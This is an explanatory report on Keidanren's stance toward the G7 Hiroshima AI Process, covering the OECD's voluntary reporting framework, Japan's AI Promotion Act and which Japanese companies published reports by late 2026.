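# Keidanren and company reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

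## The Hiroshima code, its reporting framework and Keidanren

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, has backed the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), the G7's voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, and has preferred voluntary effort to binding rules. By the end of November 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had published 60 reports under the scheme, including 17 from Japan, more than from any other country. The Japanese government's role in recruiting those companies is much easier to document than Keidanren's. The reports are the companies' own accounts, and the OECD does not check their accuracy.

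### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, when Japan held the group's presidency and generative AI was spreading fast. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) reproduces their instruction to ministers in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). Ministers were to hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year through a G7 working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. On 30 October, the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed the resulting guiding principles and Code of Conduct, and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the Code.

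The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is soft law, which steers conduct without legal penalties. It is for organisations that develop the most advanced systems, including foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses). Most of its verbs are "should" and "encourage", and organisations should apply its 11 actions in proportion to the risk.

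Under actions 1 and 2, developers should test their systems before and after release, partly through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and should monitor released systems for vulnerabilities and misuse. The risks under action 1 include help with biological or nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation. Under action 6, developers should protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft by outsiders or staff, and under action 11 they should protect personal data and intellectual property.

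Four more actions deal with openness. Developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do (3), share information about incidents (4), disclose their governance and risk policies (5) and, where the technology allows, give users a way to recognise AI-made content, such as a watermark (7). The other three are to prioritise safety research (8), apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and education (9), and help develop international technical standards (10).

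The G7 asked organisations to follow the Code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and it left each country free to implement them in its own way. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties.

The G7 also promised monitoring tools in the Code. G7 ministers put a proposal for them on their work plan in December 2023 and specified at Trento in March 2024 that the tools would cover organisations that commit to the Code voluntarily. The G7's working group then sought the OECD's help. Twenty organisations from ten countries, including Japan, tested a draft questionnaire from 9 July to 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024); the G7 ministers' statement that October gives the starting date as 19 July. The testers included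 global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that sell AI auditing.

The G7 settled the reporting framework's questions at the end of 2024, and the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025. MIC announced it in Japan the same day in *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025), which named seven Japanese companies that intended to take part.

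### How a company reports

An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD member country, a GPAI member or a country that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Version 1.0 was meant for organisations developing advanced AI, though its first users included a Korean preparatory school. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now explicitly invites deployers and providers too, so a company that only uses other firms' models can take part.

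The respondent fills in an online questionnaire. Both versions have the same seven sections, each corresponding to some of the Code's actions. The table follows the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*.

| Section | Main subjects | Code actions | Numbered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | Classifying risks, testing, receiving and sharing incident reports | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 6 |
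| 2. Risk management and information security | Mitigation, data quality, copyright, privacy, cybersecurity, AI agents | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| 3. Transparency reporting | Public documents on capabilities and limits, sources of training data | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 6 |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, staff training, incident records | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, watermarks and labels | 7, 10 | 2 |
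| 6. Research and investment | Safety research, social and environmental effects | 1, 7, 8 | 2 |
| 7. Human and global interests | Digital literacy, projects for public benefit | 9 | 2 |

Each organisation writes its own answers. MIC's *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for first-time respondents, addresses the executives who make the final decision on the answers, the engineers who build and run the systems, and the legal, security and risk staff. The OECD's rules for version 1.0, repeated in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, require the organisation to answer every question and attest that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. It can answer "not applicable" to many questions. It must leave out confidential material because the OECD publishes the whole text.

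Before publication, the OECD's staff check whether the organisation comes from an eligible country, whether it has answered all the questions, and whether its links work. They may ask for further information in private, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. In a more recent disclaimer, the OECD says it does not review, screen, verify or redact the content before publication. A false or uninformative answer could therefore be published if the form was complete.

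The reports appear in full on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy website, under the name of the reporting organisation. Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire are also listed, with their logos, under what the OECD calls the HAIP Brand. The OECD states that this listing neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the Code.

The OECD's rules require organisations to submit a new report at least every 12 months, but its announcements of version 2.0 only invite them to update each year. Reports can stay on the public list past the 12-month deadline. SoftBank's report from April 2025 was still there at the end of November 2026, with no newer one.

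The only sanction is removal from the HAIP Brand page, and a company that never reports faces no consequence under the scheme. The OECD may delist an organisation that turns out to come from an ineligible country, lets its report lapse for more than a year or ignores a request for more information. It may also delist one that gave information it did not believe was accurate, or that acted inconsistently with its own report. That last ground could be serious, since it would make a company's description of itself a standard for its behaviour. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and its rules describe no inspections, so somebody else would have to find the discrepancy first.

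### Version 2.0

In version 1.0, companies answered 39 questions in free text of any length. At the launch, the OECD (2025) had promised comparable information on how companies manage risk, but free text turned out to be a poor way to collect it.

The fullest outside account of the problem is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. It draws on the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed the framework or might use it. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten also covered particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Some companies gave links instead of explanations, and the linked pages can change.

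Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Small firms lacked the staff to work out what a good answer would look like, and some specialised companies thought the exercise was only for makers of foundation models. The study recommended a mix of structured and open questions, with guidance for each type of company. G7 ministers had already asked the OECD in December 2025 to make the published reports easier to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

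The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) said it wanted to widen participation beyond the large model developers, especially among small and medium-sized firms. MIC counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use the new form. Reports submitted by 1 September 2026 were to feed into the OECD's next analysis.

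The main change is that respondents now tick boxes and add text. For example, a company marks the testing methods it uses, from internal red-teaming to public benchmarks, and then describes who decides to release a system and on what evidence. It also states whether it is a model developer, an application developer or a deployer, and symbols beside each question show which of these should answer. The question on sources of training data is recommended only for model developers, so a small deployer need not explain data it has never seen. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. A company that builds or uses agents indicates whether it limits what they can do, logs their actions and lets a person interrupt them.

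How much this reduces the work is debatable. The numbered questions fell from 39 to 31, but they carry some 40 lettered follow-ups, many of which require written answers. The benefit to readers is clearer, since anyone can now count how many companies say they use outside red-teamers. That was laborious when the answer lay somewhere in 60 pages of prose. But a ticked box is no better evidence of what a company does than a written answer. Bogen and colleagues had also wanted companies to disclose whether an outsider had audited any part of their submission. The new form has questions on independent testing of AI systems, but none on an audit of the report itself.

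### Keidanren

Keidanren is Japan's main association of large companies and industry bodies. Business leaders founded it in August 1946 to help rebuild the economy, and it took its present form in 2002 by merging with Nikkeiren, the employers' federation that handled labour relations. According to Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), it had 1,580 corporate members, 150 member associations and 33 special members on 1 April 2026.

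Keidanren's job is to collect companies' views, turn them into policy proposals and press the government to adopt them. Around 70 committees divide the work by subject, and about a third of them cover particular countries or regions. For its yearly deregulation requests, for example, Keidanren gathers members' wishes, compiles them and hands the result to the responsible minister, as it did on 19 December 2025. Sometimes it also helps to carry out a proposal. In May 2025 it published a plan for sharing industrial data, and a month later it set up a public-private council with the government's Digital Agency to pursue the work. Keidanren shows clearly how it collects views and what it proposes, but reveals much less about how a committee drafts a text and how members presumably bargain over it. Several of its chairs since 2002 have also sat on major government councils, so the federation does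 not depend on written proposals alone.

Keidanren's Digital Economy Promotion Committee handles digital policy. A separate OECD advisory committee deals with the OECD, which hosts the reporting framework, and Keidanren is one of the national federations that advise the OECD through Business at OECD (BIAC). Other committees, on cybersecurity and on intellectual property and international standards, also deal with subjects in the Code. The Keidanren report for 2026 never mentions the Hiroshima AI Process. It discusses AI mostly as a field for investment, alongside semiconductors and robots, and as a reason Japan will need more electricity. The process was evidently not among the achievements Keidanren most wanted to show, but annual reports are selective, so the omission does not prove that it did nothing.

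Keidanren can influence its members but has little other power over them. It urges them to follow its Charter of Corporate Behavior, a general code of business conduct. It can recommend that a company report under HAIP but cannot require it, and companies submit their reports directly to the OECD.

Executives of several reporting companies nonetheless hold senior posts in Keidanren. In June 2026 its vice chairs included the chairman of the telecommunications group NTT and the president of the computer maker Fujitsu. The president of the technology company NEC and the chairman of the industrial group Hitachi were vice chairs of its Board of Councillors. These ties gave Keidanren an easy way to encourage reporting, but they are not evidence that it did so. NTT, Fujitsu and NEC were on the list of intending participants that MIC published on the day the framework opened.

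## Keidanren's case for voluntary rules

Keidanren set out its position on AI governance on 17 October 2023, thirteen days before the G7 published the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. It wanted companies to manage most AI risks themselves, with guidance from the government, but thought some uses of AI needed regulation by law. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is close to that position and, if anything, lighter, since it adds no binding rules even for those uses.

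### The 2023 strategy

Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) mostly argues for using more AI. Keidanren thought it unrealistic to stop the technology, whatever the risks, and wanted a national strategy under a single command centre. On governance, it said the government should regulate AI appropriately where it affects human life, human rights or other fundamental matters, but should not excessively restrict other uses. It advised against relying on legal regulation alone and called for respect for voluntary efforts, norms, market principles and soft law.

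Keidanren also asked for safeguards against dominant AI companies that abuse their bargaining power, and for a system that would return some of the profits from AI to the owners of training content. But it did not list the uses that affect life or rights, or explain what appropriate regulation would involve. Its call for such regulation could therefore justify a few new rules for hospitals and carmakers, or something like the EU's AI Act.

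The Hiroshima AI Process had not yet produced its Code, so Keidanren could endorse only the process itself. It called on governments to build on the process and coordinate their systems, and it wanted Japan to take a leading role through the OECD and GPAI. Its motive was partly commercial, because it expected international rulemaking to help Japan compete.

Keidanren wanted a say in how openly foreign AI platforms publish their specifications and run their services, but it also wanted Japan to resist other governments' demands for Japanese companies' data, algorithms and models. The HAIP questionnaire, which came later, suits both aims fairly well because foreign developers can use it to explain their practices, while Japanese developers can leave out anything confidential.

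### How well the argument holds

Keidanren's reasons are brief and spread across the strategy, but together they form an argument. AI changes fast, so governance has to be flexible. Developers, service providers and users share responsibility for it, so all of them have to take part. If countries write their rules separately, those rules may contradict each other or restrict AI too much. Heavy demands on developers and service providers would hold the technology back. The government should therefore keep legal regulation for the gravest uses and leave room for voluntary effort elsewhere.

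The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses of AI. It also imposes duties on companies involved in uses it classes as high-risk, and separate duties on makers of general-purpose models. Authorities can fine those who break the rules.

Keidanren was right that rapid change in AI is a problem for detailed statutes. The AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), a summary of public comments on the draft report that led to the AI Promotion Act, contains an example. The draft noted that other countries set rules according to a model's scale, such as the amount of computation used to train it, although developers had since built strong models that did not depend on scale. Thresholds based on scale can therefore go out of date quickly.

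But the speed of AI is a much better reason to keep technical detail out of statutes than to avoid binding duties altogether. Legislators can write a general duty into law and leave the detail to documents that are easier to revise. At a hearing in September 2024, an expert on international standards described how the EU does this, according to the minutes of the AI Policy Study Group (2024). The AI Act contains the requirements, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write matching standards. This works only if the standards are ready in time.

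Shared responsibility is the weakest of Keidanren's reasons for voluntary rules. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a Japanese supplier, which built it on an American company's model, and the system misses a tumour. Each of the three can blame the other two. Hitachi said in its comments on the draft report that responsibility tends to be unclear when several companies supply one AI system. Voluntary guidelines can encourage the three to cooperate, but they cannot settle who must compensate the patient. The EU gives providers and deployers separate legal duties. Keidanren itself had called for clearer responsibilities in 2023, and a law is one of the better ways to get them.

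The case from international consistency is stronger, but consistency alone doesn't require voluntary rules, because common rules could also be binding. If Japan's only aim were to match its trading partners, it could copy the EU's law, which Japanese companies have to obey anyway when they sell AI systems there. The reason to favour a voluntary code is that the large economies disagree about legislation. Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in a policy recommendation published by the University of Tokyo, judged that countries would struggle to align their AI laws in the short term, and looked to incentives instead. They noted that shareholders had filed more proposals on AI transparency since 2023, and that investors can use only what companies publish. On this view, a voluntary report can have consequences for a company even if no regulator reads it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements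 and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the G7 members' AI regulations and treated the Code as a step towards a common framework.

Vera Jourova, then the European Commission's digital chief, saw the Code as a bridge until regulation was in place, according to Foo Yun Chee's Reuters story *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies*. Keidanren and the Commission could therefore both support the Code while expecting different things to follow it.

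Keidanren's remaining argument was that binding rules could deter developers, but it gave no figures for the burden, whose size matters a great deal here. Small firms have a real complaint, since a reporting duty that a large company can easily handle can take up much of a start-up's time. Legislators can, however, exempt small firms or confine duties to risky uses. Light regulation had not obviously helped Japan either. The AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *中間とりまとめ 概要*, an overview of their final report, noted widespread public anxiety about AI and the view that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using it, at a time when Japan had no general AI statute. Clear binding rules might have reassured some people who were holding back, though nobody had tested that in Japan.

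The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones do nothing about companies that choose not to follow them, and can even put companies that do follow them at a disadvantage. When the government consulted on its AI guidelines in early 2024, a group of comments from Google and several industry bodies included a warning that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as obligatory in practice, while foreign companies feel no such duty. A year later, SoftBank commented on the draft report that some foreign operators might weigh the risk of penalties against the profit and move into grey areas, so it asked for consistent regulation of domestic and foreign firms.

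Keidanren could answer part of this by pointing out that existing Japanese law already binds companies that use AI, whether or not they sign up to voluntary rules. The Japan Association of New Economy, a rival federation with many internet companies, cited lending as an example in its comments on the draft. The EU classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but Japan already regulates that business through its laws on moneylending and instalment sales. Keidanren had also accepted regulation where human rights are at stake, which would cover many of the worst cases.

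Keidanren's division of AI by use works well for a hiring tool or a medical device, but less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Much of the Code's first two actions concerns this kind of risk, and the EU has separate duties for general-purpose models. In its 2023 strategy, Keidanren discussed foundation models mainly as something Japan needed to get better at building.

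### What Keidanren asked of soft law

The government's AI Guidelines for Business gave Keidanren a chance to say what good soft law would look like. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry consulted on the draft from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and received comments from 47 organisations, including Keidanren. The ministries grouped similar comments together when they published the results, so only some can be traced to Keidanren.

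The most revealing comment came jointly from Keidanren and JEITA, the electronics industry's association. Under the draft, companies "should" respond to both local laws and stakeholders' expectations. The two associations argued that companies should comply with the law but decide for themselves how to respond to stakeholders. They wanted the guidelines to express only an expectation on the second point, and the ministries changed the text.

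Keidanren and JEITA also asked the ministries to note that the list of information companies might give stakeholders was only a set of examples, because the right information varies from case to case. Keidanren alone asked for the same note on a list of facts about datasets. The ministries accepted both requests. Keidanren also wanted to replace the borrowed English word "accountability" in one passage with the Japanese for "responsibility to explain", to distinguish accountability from transparency. This would have narrowed the meaning, because a footnote in the draft said accountability included legal responsibility. The ministries said only that they would consider the comment in future revisions.

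Keidanren also asked the ministries to name the types of risk that companies should manage and to include ways of estimating their impact. This was consistent with its 2023 strategy, in which it wanted guidelines to be specific and predictable. Keidanren wanted the government to be precise about the risks but flexible about what companies disclose. A company can reasonably want both, but if every item on a disclosure list is optional, companies may disclose different items, which makes the results hard to compare.

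### The seat on the AI Policy Study Group

Keidanren then had a seat on the AI Policy Study Group, the panel that prepared Japan's AI law. The group first met in August 2024, led by the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo. Its minutes for 10 September list Miho Naganuma as both head of the international strategy working group in Keidanren's Digital Economy Promotion Committee and a senior specialist at NEC. The panel also included staff from Fujitsu, NTT, a software association and a deep-learning association, as well as academics, lawyers and a consumer group.

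Business was well represented, but what Naganuma argued there is unknown. Each member commented at the end of the September meeting, but the minutes don't name the speakers. Several leaned towards relying on existing sector-specific laws, supplemented by soft law. Others thought important matters sometimes needed hard law, or wanted more discussion of where to draw the line. One member suggested that legal rules could protect companies as well as constrain them. Any of these comments could have been Naganuma's, so even the pro-business ones can't be reliably attributed to Keidanren.

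Prime Minister Fumio Kishida also partly set the panel's direction before it heard any evidence. At its first meeting he gave it four principles: promote innovation while dealing with risk, keep up with fast change, make Japan's system work with those of other countries, and have the government buy and use AI properly. The second and third are close to Keidanren's own premises. Most of the companies that testified also favoured soft law.

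Naganuma also attended the joint meeting of 26 December 2024, according to the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The government opened the draft report to public comment the next day. By 23 January it had received 4,557 comments, 4,217 of them from individuals. Many individuals wanted penalties, arguing that companies' voluntary efforts had failed to stop deepfake pornography and the unauthorised use of artists' work, and that only legal sanctions would.

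Keidanren is not among the 38 organisations in the consultation summary, possibly because it already had a seat on the panel. JEITA, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, SoftBank and NTT Data commented separately. NEC asked, among other things, for the passage on HAIP to be updated because the discussions on the reporting framework had finished.

The final version of this interim report, the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), came out on 4 February 2025, three days before the OECD opened the reporting framework. The draft had proposed respecting companies' autonomy and using legal regulation only for problems that voluntary efforts could not be expected to solve. The overview of the final version recommends a mix of law and guidelines, government guidelines in line with HAIP, and a stronger central body to direct AI policy. It also recommends that the government collect information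 and advise companies, and that companies cooperate.

This closely matches what Keidanren had asked for in 2023, including the command centre. The similarity does not prove that Keidanren brought it about, because the prime minister, most of the companies that testified and several American technology firms all wanted something similar, and Japan had championed HAIP from the start. Keidanren was probably one of many advocates of an approach the government already preferred.

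### Business at OECD's statement

Business at OECD (BIAC), an international business lobby, published its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* on 14 April 2025. BIAC gave the framework fairly cautious praise, calling it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global AI governance. It hoped the common format would make companies' measures against risk easier to compare and help good practice spread. It also wanted different countries' regulations to work together, because this benefits companies that operate across borders.

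BIAC qualified its support by describing reporting as voluntary and "at the discretion of individual organizations", and by stressing that the framework was for developers of the most advanced systems. The OECD has since dropped the restriction to those developers. Keidanren is a member of BIAC, but BIAC's statement does not mention it and is weak evidence of what Keidanren itself thought about reporting.

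### The AI Promotion Act and what followed

The government had considered measures slightly tougher than guidelines. Jiji's *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (January 2025) reported that the government planned a bill that would let it publicly name AI businesses involved in human rights abuses, but would not include penalties.

The AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, is effectively addressed to companies. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but there is no penalty for refusing.

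The Act matches Keidanren's preference for voluntary means almost completely. It matches Keidanren's other demand, for appropriate regulation of uses that affect life and human rights, less closely, because it creates no such regulation and leaves these uses to existing laws. Whether this satisfies the 2023 strategy depends on how much Keidanren thought existing laws already covered, which is unclear from the strategy.

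The later guidelines are also less specific than Keidanren had wanted. The government adopted them under Article 13 of the Act on 19 December 2025. In the draft, it declined to set a single definition or absolute standard of appropriate AI and left companies to act voluntarily according to their circumstances. The Japan Association of New Economy supported this approach in its *「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）」に対する意見書* (2025), but complained that a consultation of about a week was too short to gather industry's views. The Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ指針（案）」に対する意見募集の結果概要* records 377 comments. Some respondents wanted the government to require technology for identifying AI-made content, while others asked it to clarify its standards or to leave decisions to business.

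Keidanren returned to the subject in *科学技術立国戦略* (May 2026), a long-term strategy for science and technology that does not mention HAIP. For robots that run on AI, the strategy asks the government to revise regulations that assume a human does the work. It says new rules should mostly be "guardrails", which spell out what is prohibited and allow everything else. This is more concrete than anything in the 2023 passage on governance. A list of prohibitions could well be binding, but Keidanren did not say whether it should be.

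In the same document, Keidanren was willing to consider legally binding rules for biotechnology. It singled out work on human embryos and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities, because of public unease and the danger of accidents or misuse. For AI it raised questions instead, such as how to prevent discrimination in hiring and who is responsible when a medical system makes a mistake. So Keidanren has no objection in principle to binding rules for dangerous technology. In 2023 it had asked for regulation of AI uses that affect life and human rights, but neither strategy says which legal duties that would involve.

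Japanese companies still have reason to take the soft law seriously. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, from the American research institute NBR, warns that people sometimes mistake Japan's approach for a hands-off one. One Asia Lawyers likewise advises companies not to assume they can do nothing, because the December guidelines and the government's AI Guidelines for Business, last revised in March 2026, shape what others expect of them.

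The arrangement may not last. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan, which commits the government to actively and continuously reviewing its system for governing AI, including the Act.

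## Which companies reported, and who encouraged them

In February 2025, on the day the OECD opened the framework, MIC named seven Japanese companies that had promised to report: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. All seven had reported by the end of April. MIC therefore had their commitments before any company had published a report. At least five belong to Keidanren, but there is no similar public evidence that Keidanren asked them to take part.

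### The Japanese reports

Seven Japanese organisations published reports in April 2025, starting with NTT and the AI start-up Preferred Networks on 11 April and ending with Rakuten on 23 April. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists all seven among the first 19 organisations to report. Four more Japanese organisations have joined them since: the industrial group Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA in November 2025, the medical start-up Ubie in October 2026, and Cognisant in November 2026.

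The dates below come from the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026. The list does not give each report's version, so the table counts every report dated after version 2.0 launched on 28 May 2026 as version 2.0.

| Company | Version 1.0 report | Version 2.0 report | Keidanren member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | 11 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Yes (June 2026) |
| Preferred Networks | 11 April 2025 | None | Unconfirmed |
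| NEC | 15 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Yes (June 2026) |
| SoftBank | 16 April 2025 | None | Yes (joined by October 2023) |
| KDDI | 18 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Yes (June 2024) |
| Fujitsu | 22 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Yes (June 2026) |
| Rakuten | 23 April 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Unconfirmed; reportedly left in 2011 |
| Hitachi | 13 November 2025 | 2 October 2026 | Yes (June 2026) |
| ABEJA | 18 November 2025 | None | Unconfirmed |
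| Ubie | None | 2 October 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| Cognisant | None | 10 November 2026 | Unconfirmed |

Six of the nine companies that reported in 2025 have published a second report. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA have not. The first reports from SoftBank and Preferred Networks are more than seven months past the OECD's 12-month limit, and ABEJA's is less than two weeks past it.

Going by publication dates, Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten also updated late, with more than 17 months between reports. The OECD may have caused some of that delay. Its list shows no new reports from any country between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026, when it published 31 at once. It assigns the new reports from NTT, KDDI and Hitachi to the second quarter of 2026, so these companies may have finished them well before October. Companies also had a good reason to wait for the new questionnaire, since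 a report on the old form would soon have looked out of date.

### Keidanren's members among them

Keidanren's documents confirm that six of the eleven are members. The evidence is clearest for NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi, whose leaders held senior Keidanren posts in June 2026. Keidanren (2026) lists NTT's executive chairman, Jun Sawada, as chair of its Committee on Science and Technology Strategy. KDDI's president was one of the chairs of the startup committee in June 2024, according to Keidanren's *スタートアップ振興に向けた経団連の取り組み* (2024), an overview of its work on startups.

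SoftBank is a more recent member. When Keidanren introduced the company to other members in October 2023, SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, said it wanted to take an active part in policy proposals and surveys.

Rakuten's participation doesn't fit easily with the view that Keidanren organised the reporting. Rakuten reportedly left the federation in 2011, yet it made the same commitment as the other companies in February 2025 and reported within days of them. The Japan Association of New Economy's September 2025 brochure names both Rakuten and Preferred Networks in its company lists. This doesn't show whether either belongs to Keidanren, because a company can join more than one federation.

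Some foreign companies that reported also have ties to Keidanren. Keidanren introduced Amazon as a new member in April 2019, and Amazon reported in October 2025. The OECD lists Amazon's report under the United States, along with those of Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the six companies has a separate report from its Japanese arm. Keidanren membership is unconfirmed for the other five.

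The six Japanese organisations confirmed as Keidanren members wrote 11 of Japan's 17 reports, but they make up about 0.4% of Keidanren's 1,580 corporate members. Even if all eleven Japanese organisations that reported were members, the share would be 0.7%. Judging Keidanren by this share is harsh for version 1.0, because few of its members develop advanced AI, but fairer for version 2.0.

The companies whose leaders run Keidanren provide a better test. Its officers on 29 May 2025 included leaders of Sony, Toyota and the banking groups Mitsubishi UFJ, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui (Keidanren, 2025). These companies have the staff and money to fill in a questionnaire, and very likely at least one of them uses AI in ways the new form covers. None had published a report by the end of November 2026. If Keidanren's leaders were pressing members to report, they had not persuaded several of their own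 companies.

### Japan's place in the world total

Worldwide participation grew slowly until version 2.0 and then quickly. The final row below counts each organisation once, however many reports it has published, and counts the Canadian company TELUS and its subsidiary TELUS Digital separately.

| Date | Organisations | From Japan | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
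| Early December 2025 | 24 | 9 | 38% |
| 1 May 2026 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| 30 November 2026 | 44 | 11 | 25% |

The 24 organisations in December 2025 came from eight countries, and the 44 a year later came from eleven. Japan still has the most organisations, narrowly ahead of France with ten and the United States with nine. Japan leads the United States by more in reports, 17 to 14, partly because six Japanese companies have reported twice.

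All ten French organisations reported for the first time in 2026. That year's 35 reports include ten from France and eight from Japan. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, the year of version 2.0, and Japan held it when the process began. This pattern suggests that companies report when their government has a stake in the scheme, although the figures alone can't show how the French companies came to take part.

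MIC counted 57 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0. Six months after version 2.0 launched, the OECD's site had only 35 reports from 2026, so at least 22 of those organisations had not published one. By contrast, all seven Japanese companies that pledged in February 2025 published reports within eleven weeks.

### The government's part

MIC's February 2025 announcement is the best evidence of who got the first Japanese companies to report. Dropping out would have embarrassed a company that MIC had named publicly.

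MIC did not explain how it obtained the commitments. It may have approached the companies, or they may have volunteered after following the G7 talks. MIC was well placed to ask, because it regulates telecommunications in Japan, where NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and Rakuten all run networks. A request from MIC would explain why Rakuten was on the list alongside Keidanren's members. A regulator's request for a voluntary report can be hard to refuse, though there is no evidence that MIC pressured any of the companies.

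MIC reviewed the version 1.0 reports for common answers and good practice when preparing its June 2026 guide for first-time respondents. The guide explains the purpose of each question and what an answer could contain, and includes a glossary of terms such as drift analysis (checking whether a model's data have changed since training).

The guide also covers a Canadian government toolkit for small firms that use AI. The toolkit identifies three of the Code's actions as especially hard for these firms: assessing risks throughout a system's life, watching for problems after release, and helping to develop technical standards. A small firm is unlikely to be able to write international standards itself, so the toolkit suggests buying from vendors that comply with such standards and looking for chances to join industry-led work.

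The guide offers practical help, but it was poorly timed. MIC based it on answers to version 1.0 of the form and published it just after version 2.0 had replaced that version. MIC warned that some questions, and the way of answering them, had changed. Companies also had less than three months to use the guide before the OECD's 1 September cut-off for its next analysis. Only two new Japanese organisations, Ubie and Cognisant, have published reports since the guide came out. The OECD assigns Ubie's report to the second quarter of 2026, so Ubie may have started it before the guide was available.

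The government has promoted HAIP through diplomacy as well. In May 2024 Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group for countries that support the process. The group adopted its Action Plan 2026 at its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 16 March 2026. Japan has also set up a Partners' Community for companies, international organisations and civil society. Ten organisations joined the community in October 2025, including the advocacy group CAIDP.

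Keidanren's membership in the Partners' Community is unconfirmed. Membership would show that it supports the process, but not that it recruited companies to report. Membership is also separate from reporting, since CAIDP is a member but has not published a report of its own.

### The University of Tokyo's events

Researchers did much of the work of explaining the framework to companies. Arisa Ema's group at the University of Tokyo held a public event on 28 July 2025, three months after the first reports. Ema's *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは* (2025) gives the programme. An MIC official opened the event, the OECD's Karine Perset introduced HAIP by video, Ema presented the results of interviews with companies that had reported, and a Cabinet Office official closed the event.

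The panel included staff from Microsoft's Japanese arm, NEC and Preferred Networks, so companies considering a report could hear from others that had already reported. NEC's panellist, Miho Naganuma, had also led a Keidanren working group and sat on the AI Policy Study Group. Naganuma is the closest personal link between Keidanren and the effort to promote reporting, but the programme lists only the NEC affiliation.

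A second event, on 27 November 2025, was closer to a training session. Companies that had reported gave presentations in the first half, which the organisers streamed on YouTube, and staff from several companies took part in the second half. According to the University of Tokyo, participants learned how to gather information inside a company, reach agreement between departments and run the necessary meetings. Three University of Tokyo bodies and the Japan Deep Learning Association organised the event, with official support from the Cabinet Office, MIC, Japan's AI Safety Institute and an Osaka University centre. Keidanren did not organise or officially support it.

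The teaching material was Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *AIガバナンスに資する透明性レポート ハンドブック* (2025), a handbook with worksheets. It presents reporting as a job for the whole organisation, including executives, engineers, lawyers, public relations and human resources. It describes the worksheets as a starting point for discussion, not a manual for building a perfect system. That probably suits a company with no AI policy better than a long list of requirements would.

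The university group made a more direct sales pitch in the flyer for the handbook, promising companies greater trust from buyers and investors, better internal risk management, help with recruitment, and consistency with the AI Promotion Act. It told small firms they could join with minimal preparation because the framework is not legally binding and requires no audit.

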